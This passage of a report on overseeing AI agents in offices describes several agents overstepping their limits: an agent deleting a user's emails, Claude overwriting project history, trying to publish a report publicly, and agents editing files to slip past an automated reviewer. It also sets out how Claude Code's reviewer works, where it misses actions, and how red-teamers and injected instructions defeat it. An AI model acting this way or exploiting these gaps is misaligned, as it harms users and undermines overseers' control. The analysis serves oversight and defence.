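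One group decided on every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote their own rules |
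|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the reviewer group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

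Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (67%), compared with 40% in the group that decided everything and 46% in the reviewer group. Participants had also said before the session what they would want in particular cases, and they later approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

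It isn't clear why the people with rules approved more. Yan's counts imply that about 52% of this group's prompts were for overreach, compared with 39% for the people who decided every action, so rare errors can't be the explanation. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel they had already been careful, but they weren't asked for their reasons.

Assignment to the groups was also not fully random. The software assigned the first participants at random, but all the later recruits went to the rules group to enlarge it. Among the 94 people from the first round, the gap with the group that decided everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

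Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Overreach in this study meant anything outside the assigned task, and all 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Nobody's money or privacy was at stake. A lawyer would probably be stricter about an unrequested email to an insurer, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to a law firm. The finding about "ask" applies better there. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be busier, though it can look like the cautious middle choice.

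The reviewer group's result depends heavily on how the reviewer handled the actions it flagged. It referred all seven overreach actions to people, who then approved nearly half of them. If it had instead blocked all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped every overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

A plain rule such as "never delete anything" also works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a language-model classifier to sort tools by what they do and compared its labels for 120 tools with those of human annotators. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. An office agent may have only a few dozen tools, so whoever installs it can sort them by hand.

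### Rules that grow wider

Programmers often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counted 5% who had allowed every command and another 43% who had allowed any program in a language such as Python, but it doesn't say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing any Python program is nearly as broad as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger.

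These figures describe programmers and come from a company that was arguing for its automated reviewer. But they fit the company's other data, in which most users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again". A person who widens a rule in the middle of a job wants the interruptions to stop, and the broadest rule stops the most interruptions. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, which may be why so few chose "allow".

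An associate could easily do what the programmers did. After the third prompt about an email to Maria Okafor, the client in the settlement, the associate might allow all email when they meant only email to her. Yan suggests that software could notice this pattern and offer the narrower rule, which would allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Even that rule would be too permissive for legal advice, but it would suit appointment reminders. The firm should also require someone other than the person being interrupted to approve any change to the rules.

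### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example of an automated reviewer because Anthropic has described it in detail. It began as a preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company's guide for users, *Permission modes*, sets out the order in which the software handles an action:

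1. **Standing rules come first.** A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule sends it to the user, so the reviewer can't overrule either. An "allow" rule usually lets the action run, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program.
2. **Some actions skip the reviewer.** The agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without a check.
3. **The reviewer checks nearly everything else.** This includes most shell commands and requests to outside services.
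4. **The agent gets the reason for a block.** It can then look for a safer way to do the job.
5. **Repeated blocks bring back the user.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to ordinary prompts. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, the software blocks the action, which is a fail-safe default.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the third step. The reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. In a test on real work, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the reasoning cut this to 0.4%.

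The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions. The software removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls so instructions hidden in a document can't reach the reviewer directly. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent gives a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

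By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, giving someone new access rights, and sending sensitive data to outside services. One rule especially relevant to offices blocks any message containing sensitive details unless the user has authorised sharing them with that recipient.

A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action. For example, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct request to overwrite it does. Other blocks are absolute. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add absolute blocks of their own.

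The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But Anthropic warns that the reviewer can lose a limit if the software drops the message stating it when compressing a long conversation. Yue thought her instruction had been lost this way before OpenClaw deleted her emails. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee.

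A reviewer built this way would receive the associate's request and the settlement email's recipient and full text. It might well stop an email to the opposing lawyers, because the associate asked for the email to go to the client. It couldn't catch the wrong deadline, because it wouldn't receive the draft terms or the opposing party's PDF.

### How much the reviewer misses

Anthropic first tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous that the user hadn't wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In one case, Claude overwrote a project's history when the user had only asked it to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change).

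Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks attacking the reviewer. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

That total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes. A separate set that Apollo kept back is a fairer test. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in normal use.

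Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the harm done and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages could be misleading because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would then be harmful, so auto mode would be no safer. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its system flagged in each mode. Users also choose the mode, and the company advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves,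 so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

### Vague requests

Automated reviewers do much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to tidy up or restart things on a company's computers. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name.

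The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something it should have left alone, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). The reviewer did not check 51 of those 115. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that held the list of jobs or stored data, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder. The reviewer allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did check (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%).

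Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they deliberately put the right and wrong targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The gap in coverage is a separate problem that offices could also have. If a clinic's booking tool stops working, an agent might edit the appointments spreadsheet directly, and a reviewer that checks only the booking tool would miss the change.

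*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of three products. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in what the agent had read. Under the answer key, for example, the user could delete only their own files, but nobody had told the reviewer about that limit.

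The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Wrongly approved, original request | Wrongly approved, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
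| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, while switching to a stronger reviewing model did not reliably help. The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

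Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. The limits a busy associate writes won't always be. Still, an associate who asks an agent to "clear out the old Okafor drafts" could add "on the settlement matter only, and only the ones I wrote" in a few seconds, and a task template could add the matter automatically.

Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, works differently from Claude Code's. It can read shortened tool results and look things up, which helps it identify what an action would affect. It also gives separate ratings for whether the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated as high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated as medium risk, usually because the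 effects seemed small or reversible.

Weighing the possible damage would be a bad way to decide what an agent may do in a law firm. Opening another client's file changes nothing on the computer and looks like a minor risk, but it may breach an ethical wall. The firm should use permissions to settle such cases before a reviewer weighs the damage.

### From coding tools to office software

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It would email administrators of larger organisations on Enterprise plans before the change reached them. Anthropic had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the published test results cover only Claude Code.

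By then Claude could send email, manage calendars and change files through Microsoft 365 if an organisation's administrators had switched this on, an ability that Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date to July. A law firm on a Team plan could therefore find that an automated reviewer now handles decisions its staff used to make. Before it lets the agent send anything, the firm should check which mode new sessions start in and whether it can still require a person's approval for email. Clinics should check too. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law, Claude Code still starts with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

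In the test closest to office work, Yang and colleagues also ran the three coding products on 36 simulated banking and Slack tasks. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code wrongly blocked about one authorised action in eight, while Codex's reviewer wrongly blocked fewer than one in a hundred. An accountant whose agent stalls on one in eight legitimate payments would soon look for a way round the reviewer.

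Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep manual approval for some messages. For *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, yet two of them kept personal control over what goes out in their names. In a law firm or clinic, the same exception would cover many of the agent's most important actions.

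### Should a reviewer replace the approver?

The case for replacing people with an automated reviewer rests partly on Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did and its performance didn't decline over a long session. It can also check hundreds of small actions that no associate would read. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Someone clicking through prompts late in the day might have taken this for just another upload. The reviewer blocked it, and the software asked the user what to do.

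An automated reviewer can be inconsistent, even though it doesn't tire. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them. It can also misjudge what the user meant, as it did with the request to clean up the PR. The associate has an advantage here because they know which Okafor drafts they meant.

A reviewer that follows the user's wishes won't protect an office from a bad request either. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user. If an associate tells the agent to send the firm's advice to the insurer, the reviewer may take the instruction as consent, whereas a partner might object that the client hasn't agreed. This supports approval by a second person, because an associate who approves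 their own request is likely to repeat the mistake.

Clients, courts and professional bodies cannot hold an automated reviewer accountable. If it lets a harmful email through, the lawyer is still responsible, and blaming the reviewer is a weak explanation if the lawyer never read the message. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action himself when he works on live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens".

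The two sides are partly comparing different things. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who skip every check, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. It said the reviewer should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. Whether auto mode would improve an office's checks therefore depends on how carefully its staff approve actions. An associate who gets forty prompts a day is probably closer to Anthropic's testers, while one who gets five emails with the sources beside them is more likely to be careful.

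The settlement agent could use both the reviewer and the associate. The reviewer would check for a strange recipient or an unexpected upload, and the associate would compare the email with the draft terms, so they would be looking for different mistakes. In the tester experiment, people added almost nothing to the reviewer because both were looking for the same dangerous command.

Willison would rather remove an agent's dangerous access altogether than depend on standing rules or automated reviewers. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worries more about attackers than accidents. In his example, the instructions for some downloaded software tell the agent to fetch files before running a test, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks like a normal part of the job, and he doubts any version of auto mode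 could stop it.

The fictional firm can't remove all of the agent's permissions, because the agent has to read the file to summarise a settlement. But if the agent can draft emails but not send them, no reviewer has to guess whether the associate consented to sending one.

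## Keeping limits and reviews effective over time

A firm that lets its agent draft emails but not send them has to make sure that limit stays in place. Somebody may add the send permission for an urgent job and forget to remove it, or a vendor may change what a tool does. An associate who approves the agent's work may also check every figure in January but only skim by June. The firm may not notice these changes unless it tests for them.

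### Two rates worth measuring

The approval rate is the easiest figure to get from the logs, but, as with Claude Code's 97%, it is weak evidence of whether anyone is checking. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but careful officials would also agree most of the time if most ratings were low and correct.

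Two other rates are more useful. The detection rate is the share of incorrect requests that approvers refuse or correct. The wrong-refusal rate is the share of correct requests they refuse. Researchers who study AI advice make the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts each kind of decision separately.

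A firm needs both rates because an associate who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate. A fall in wrong refusals can also be a bad sign. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening research, explains that when threats become rare, people raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer threats. If an associate's wrong refusals and detections both fall, the associate has probably become less willing to object.

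A colleague can measure wrong refusals by looking through the refused requests. Measuring how well reviewers detect errors is harder because nobody knows which approved requests were incorrect. To do this, the firm can plant errors or check a sample of finished work.

### Planted errors

To test security screeners, airport X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener spots it. Screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

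The score is less reliable when the images look unrealistic, because screeners who learn to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated from 51 screeners' ratings that 34% of the airport's images had visible faults or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Planted targets can also make people better at finding rare things, but the benefit seems narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of similar shapes for a rare T or O. In one experiment, the researchers mixed 50 planted trials into 150 ordinary ones. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary trials, but no more of the other letter.

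In a similar experiment with eye tracking, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. The students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often, but did not inspect more of the screen. An associate who often sees planted errors in email addresses might likewise get better at checking addresses but not deadlines. Planted trials also made up a quarter of the total, far more than an office could tolerate.

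Simulated phishing is closer to office work. An employer sends its own staff fake scam emails and shows training material to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Training cut the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so many people can't have read much.

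Two studies at companies also found little evidence that the training itself helps. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training after a failed test did not help and may have made people more likely to fall for later phishing emails. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found an improvement among 4,554 employees, but a warning about consequences worked as well as the training material. They concluded that the benefit came from the periodic reminder. Rewards for reporting suspicious emails made no difference.

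A law firm should therefore use planted errors mainly to measure how well its approvers catch mistakes, and expect the errors to work as a reminder at best. It also has to keep the difficulty constant. In the hospital trial, 1% to 2% of staff fell for some of the fake emails, while 30% fell for others. If a firm plants an obvious error in March and a subtle one in June, its detection rate will fall even if approvers are just as careful in June. Giving approvers errors from the same set, in random order, would avoid this.

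If the twelve-lawyer firm planted one error per lawyer per month, it would have 144 results a year. If the lawyers caught about 60% of the errors, the true detection rate would probably be between 52% and 68%. But a lawyer who caught seven out of twelve could have a true rate from about 32% to 81%. The firm could use the combined results to judge whether its review process works, but twelve results per lawyer are too few to rank the lawyers fairly.

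The host must block a planted email even if the associate approves it, then show the associate the error and restore the correct version. The firm should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests and should not run them on urgent matters. Each test takes a few minutes of checking and may reduce goodwill. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure its testers' performance, but neither that experiment nor the airport and phishing research tested whether planting errors makes people better at deciding whether to approve an agent's actions.

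### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People may be less easily swayed by a wrong AI answer if they have to commit to their own first. Agudo and colleagues asked members of the public to judge fictional criminal cases, and found that incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than after it.

Results with clinicians are mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds while the AI system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

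| Study | What it measured | AI's answer first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Average diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Accuracy when the AI was always wrong | 65% | 52% |

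The first three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The fourth is the most surprising. The doctors who judged first were about as accurate alone at the end of the session as at the start, but many then abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors trusted the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% more than what they heard themselves. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had got worse.

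The radiologists had the opposite problem. After seeing the AI's answer, they changed only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Making their own judgment first took them no extra time on average, but an associate might need several minutes to read the draft terms before opening the email.

Neither of these remedies involved an agent's actions, but an experiment on AI plans comes closer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they did not do significantly better than people who had no extra questions. After adjustment for differences between participants,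 their judgements were less accurate. Participants rated a longer set of questions most helpful, although it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another negative result, in which three ways of making people think first did not reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric violence.

A law firm could use the idea more narrowly. Before the settlement email appears, the associate would enter the offer and the deadline from the draft terms, and the host would compare both with the email. If the associate typed 11 December and the email gave 18 December, the screen would show the mismatch without relying on the associate to notice it. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents, but the comparison doesn't depend on people trusting their own answer over the AI's.

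### Second readers and shorter queues

Many breast screening programmes have two people read each scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system replaced the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a colleague. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. The study cites another trial in which one radiologist and an AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists but sent 38% more cases to arbitration, where readers settle disagreements.

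*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye scans, points out that arbitration can't correct an AI error that the human readers share. At a law firm, the second reader should therefore work from the draft terms without seeing whether the first approved the email. This roughly doubles the work of review, so it suits a large settlement better than routine correspondence. Laboratory evidence for a second reader is also mixed, since Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which a second searcher didn't.

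Only indirect evidence supports capping the number of requests each person reviews. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the company didn't test a cap. A firm could spread its planted errors across the day and set a limit near the point where detection starts to fall. Work above the limit would then wait until the next day or go to somebody else. Making people wait a few seconds before they can click "approve" would hold up work less, but it is less promising because a similar delay in the laboratory didn't stop people from missing rare targets.

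Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a law firm's. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as largely conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A firm should therefore try a remedy on some of its work and compare detection rates before adopting it everywhere.

### Sampling finished work

Random sampling suits actions that run without approval, such as time entries and file notes. Suppose the agent completes 2,000 routine actions in a quarter and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. A partner checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors is

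(1980 ÷ 2000) × (1979 ÷ 1999) × … × ((1981 − n) ÷ (2001 − n)).

The first fraction is the chance that the first action picked is correct, the second is the chance that the next one is also correct, and so on. The product first falls below 5% when n is 277. The partner must therefore check 277 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A simpler formula ignores the size of the batch:

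n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

This gives 299 actions, which is slightly more than a batch of 2,000 needs but enough for a batch of any size. Checking only 50 would give a 40% chance of seeing an error.

At two minutes each and £90 an hour, checking 277 actions takes just over nine hours and costs £831. If the partner finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero. Finding rarer errors takes a much larger sample. If only two of the 2,000 actions were wrong, the partner would have to check 1,553 of them to have the same chance of finding one.

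The calculation also assumes that the partner recognises every error in the sample. A partner who notices only half of the errors would need to check about 555 actions.

Sampling checks actions after they have happened, so it can't prevent a mistake, but it can show that a type of action needs an approval gate or that an existing gate isn't working. The firm should also have someone other than the approving associate check a sample of approved emails. It can sample new kinds of task more heavily, as long as it doesn't treat the result as the error rate for all its work.

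### Access that builds up

Permission creep is the gradual growth of access as people add permissions and nobody removes them. An agent might get access to an extra folder for an urgent disclosure exercise, then to a partner's calendar while an assistant is on leave. Each addition is reasonable at the time. If the agent gains one folder a month, it can read 24 more folders after two years, although it may need only one or two at a time.

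An agent's access can also grow without anyone at the firm changing a setting. Surapani and colleagues warn that the company running a tool may change the tool's description and, with it, what an agent can do. They recommend fresh approval when this happens. They also list changes to the model or its instructions among the reasons to revoke an agent's access, because the agent may no longer behave as it did when someone approved it.

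Expiry dates reverse most permission creep automatically. If every extra permission ends after 30 days unless somebody renews it, forgotten permissions lapse instead of accumulating. However, an agent will sometimes stop because a permission it still needs has expired. The settlement agent mostly avoids this problem because its permissions end with each task.

Standing permissions need periodic review, perhaps every quarter. The agent's owner should see who requested each permission, why, and when the agent last used it. A long list with an "approve all" button would invite the same inattention as any other approval request, so the firm should remove any permission that nobody specifically asks to keep. Surapani and colleagues describe expiry and revocation in detail but don't measure how much harm either prevents.

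The firm should also test whether its limits hold. It can create a dummy matter with an invented client and try to open a file across an ethical wall, email an unlisted address or delete a draft. The tester should send these calls straight to the host. If the tester only asks the agent, the model may refuse, which would hide a missing permission limit. The tester can also remove a user from the dummy matter halfway through a task and see whether the next attempt to read the file fails. The firm should repeat these tests whenever the model, a tool or the policy changes.

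### Stopping an agent mid-task

When Yue's agent was deleting her emails, she had to run to her computer to stop it. An office should work out beforehand how to cut off an agent, and make sure that more than one person can do it. A sensible order is:

1. **Pause the host.** It should make no more tool calls, including calls from sub-agents.
2. **Suspend the agent's identity.** The agent can then no longer get new credentials.
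3. **Cancel the credentials already in use.** Someone may have to do this separately in the document store, the email system and any outside service.
4. **Cancel waiting work.** This includes delayed emails, scheduled tasks and requests that somebody could still approve.
5. **Check what has already happened.** The agent may have sent an email but not recorded it on the file.

Typing "stop" into the chat is only an instruction, so it can't replace the first step. The third step can fail because some services accept a token until it expires. An agent that makes one call every five seconds could make 360 more calls with a token that has 30 minutes left.

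Revoking a permission is harder when several organisations are involved. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn that a permission has ended as one of the unsolved problems. The firm should time a practice revocation on the dummy matter, with every outside service connected.

### What to log

A useful log lets somebody who wasn't there reconstruct an action from the original request to the result. The host should write it, not the agent. For the settlement email, the entries might look like this:

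| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose authority did the agent use? | The associate's, for this task on this matter, under version 12 of the policy |
| What did it read? | Draft terms of 2 December, notes of advice and the opposing party's PDF, with the version of each |
| What did it propose? | One email to Maria Okafor, with a hash of the full text |
| Who decided, and on what? | The associate approved that hash at 2.14 pm after opening clause 4 |
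| What ran? | The email system sent a message with the same hash at 2.15 pm |

The log should record proposals separately from completed actions, because the host may have blocked a call or the associate may have edited it. It should also record failed calls, changes to permissions, the model's version and refusals, which the firm needs to calculate its wrong-refusal rate. The entry showing that the associate opened clause 4 is also useful, although it doesn't prove that the associate read it.

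### Who might read the log

A log that contains the full text of every document and email is a second copy of the client's file. An IT administrator who can search it can read documents behind every ethical wall in the firm. The log should have the same access limits as the matter it describes. The firm can also log only document references and hashes, and leave the text in the matter's file. But a hash can only confirm which version of an email was sent, not recreate it, so the firm must keep the email for as long as it may need the evidence.

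Someone outside the firm may also demand the log. In a negligence claim, a record of careful checking would help the firm, but the client would benefit from an entry showing that the associate approved the email in four seconds without opening clause 9.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure, may not cover documents created with consumer AI tools. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask*, describes a February 2026 US ruling in *United States v Heppner*. The judge held that documents a defendant had created with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, partly because the provider's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties.

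The case did not concern a law firm's own agent, and a business contract may offer better confidentiality. Still, a firm should find out where its vendor keeps prompts and logs, who can read them, and whether the vendor may train on them. Adhikari, a technologist, not a lawyer, argues that firms that can produce their records will be in the best position when Australian courts consider the question.

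Firms also have to decide how long to keep all this. In the podcast *AI compliance* (2026), Diana, Craparo and colleagues explain that this depends on how a business uses the AI's output. A draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere may not be a formal record, while output that shows how a business followed a compliance process may be one. Some of the organisations they know keep Copilot data for longer in case a regulator asks for it. A law firm that did this with everything would have more confidential material to protect and more that an opponent could demand. It could instead keep approvals and sent messages as long as the matter's file and delete routine search results sooner, unless a dispute or legal duty requires it to keep them.

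## What professional rules and official guidance require

A firm's permissions, approvals and logs must also satisfy its regulator. For lawyers, one of the most detailed texts on agents is the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Bar's trustees approved in May 2026.

### California's guidance on agents

The guidance replaces a 2023 version and covers agents at the request of the California Supreme Court. Lawyers must limit an agent's access to firm systems such as email, client files and calendars, because a badly configured agent could disclose one client's information in another client's matter. They must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. No agent may file a document or communicate with a court on its own. The more an agent does alone, the more oversight the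 lawyer has to provide.

If the fictional firm were in California, its settlement agent would meet most of these conditions, because it is confined to one matter and needs approval to send email. A policy that fixed the recipient but let the agent send the email without human review would not be enough, because the State Bar calls for both safeguards and human review.

The same wording could cover messages that seem too minor to review. A clinic might let an agent confirm routine appointments and report them afterwards, but a divorce lawyer's confirmation reveals that someone is consulting a divorce lawyer. A California firm could have a lawyer approve a template and let the agent fill in only the date and time. The State Bar doesn't say whether approving a template counts as reviewing each message, so a cautious firm would have a person check the day's confirmations and release them together.

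Lawyers must also understand what an agent can do without prompting, and reassess its capabilities as vendors update their models. They can't rely on a vendor's marketing to do this. Junior lawyers have to use their own judgement too, so an associate can't defend a breach by saying a partner told them to use the agent that way.

The new guidance explains binding duties that lawyers already have, but it isn't itself a rule. LawNext (2026) noted that the 2023 version had no binding authority either. If an agent sent a client's file to a stranger, the lawyer could face discipline under the confidentiality rule, and the guidance would be good evidence of what the lawyer should have done.

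### The proposed rules

The State Bar of California is separately trying to amend the state's enforceable rules of conduct to cover AI. Its ethics committee approved a first draft in March 2026 and revised it in June. Its *Public Comment* page lists the proposals as open for comment again until 12 January 2027. Lawyers don't have to follow them unless the California Supreme Court approves them.

The State Bar of California's March draft required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, with no exception for routine tasks, as LawNext pointed out. The June version, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead requires professional judgement about every aspect of using the technology, including inputs and outputs. It keeps an explicit duty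 to verify the legal authorities a lawyer cites.

The March draft would have required a lawyer to check every file note that an agent wrote and the firm used, but under the June version a lawyer could reasonably decide that checking a sample of routine notes is enough. The wording may change again before it reaches the court.

Stephens (2026) objects in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that the draft never mentions agents, although the court had asked the committee to consider them. The supervision rules were designed for junior lawyers and paralegals. Nobody has defined "adequate supervision" for software that works faster than a person, or said which lawyer is supervising an agent that runs overnight. Stephens works for a company that sells services to lawyers. The article was published in July but quotes the March wording. The June revision partly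 addresses the complaint about checking every output, but not the complaint about supervision.

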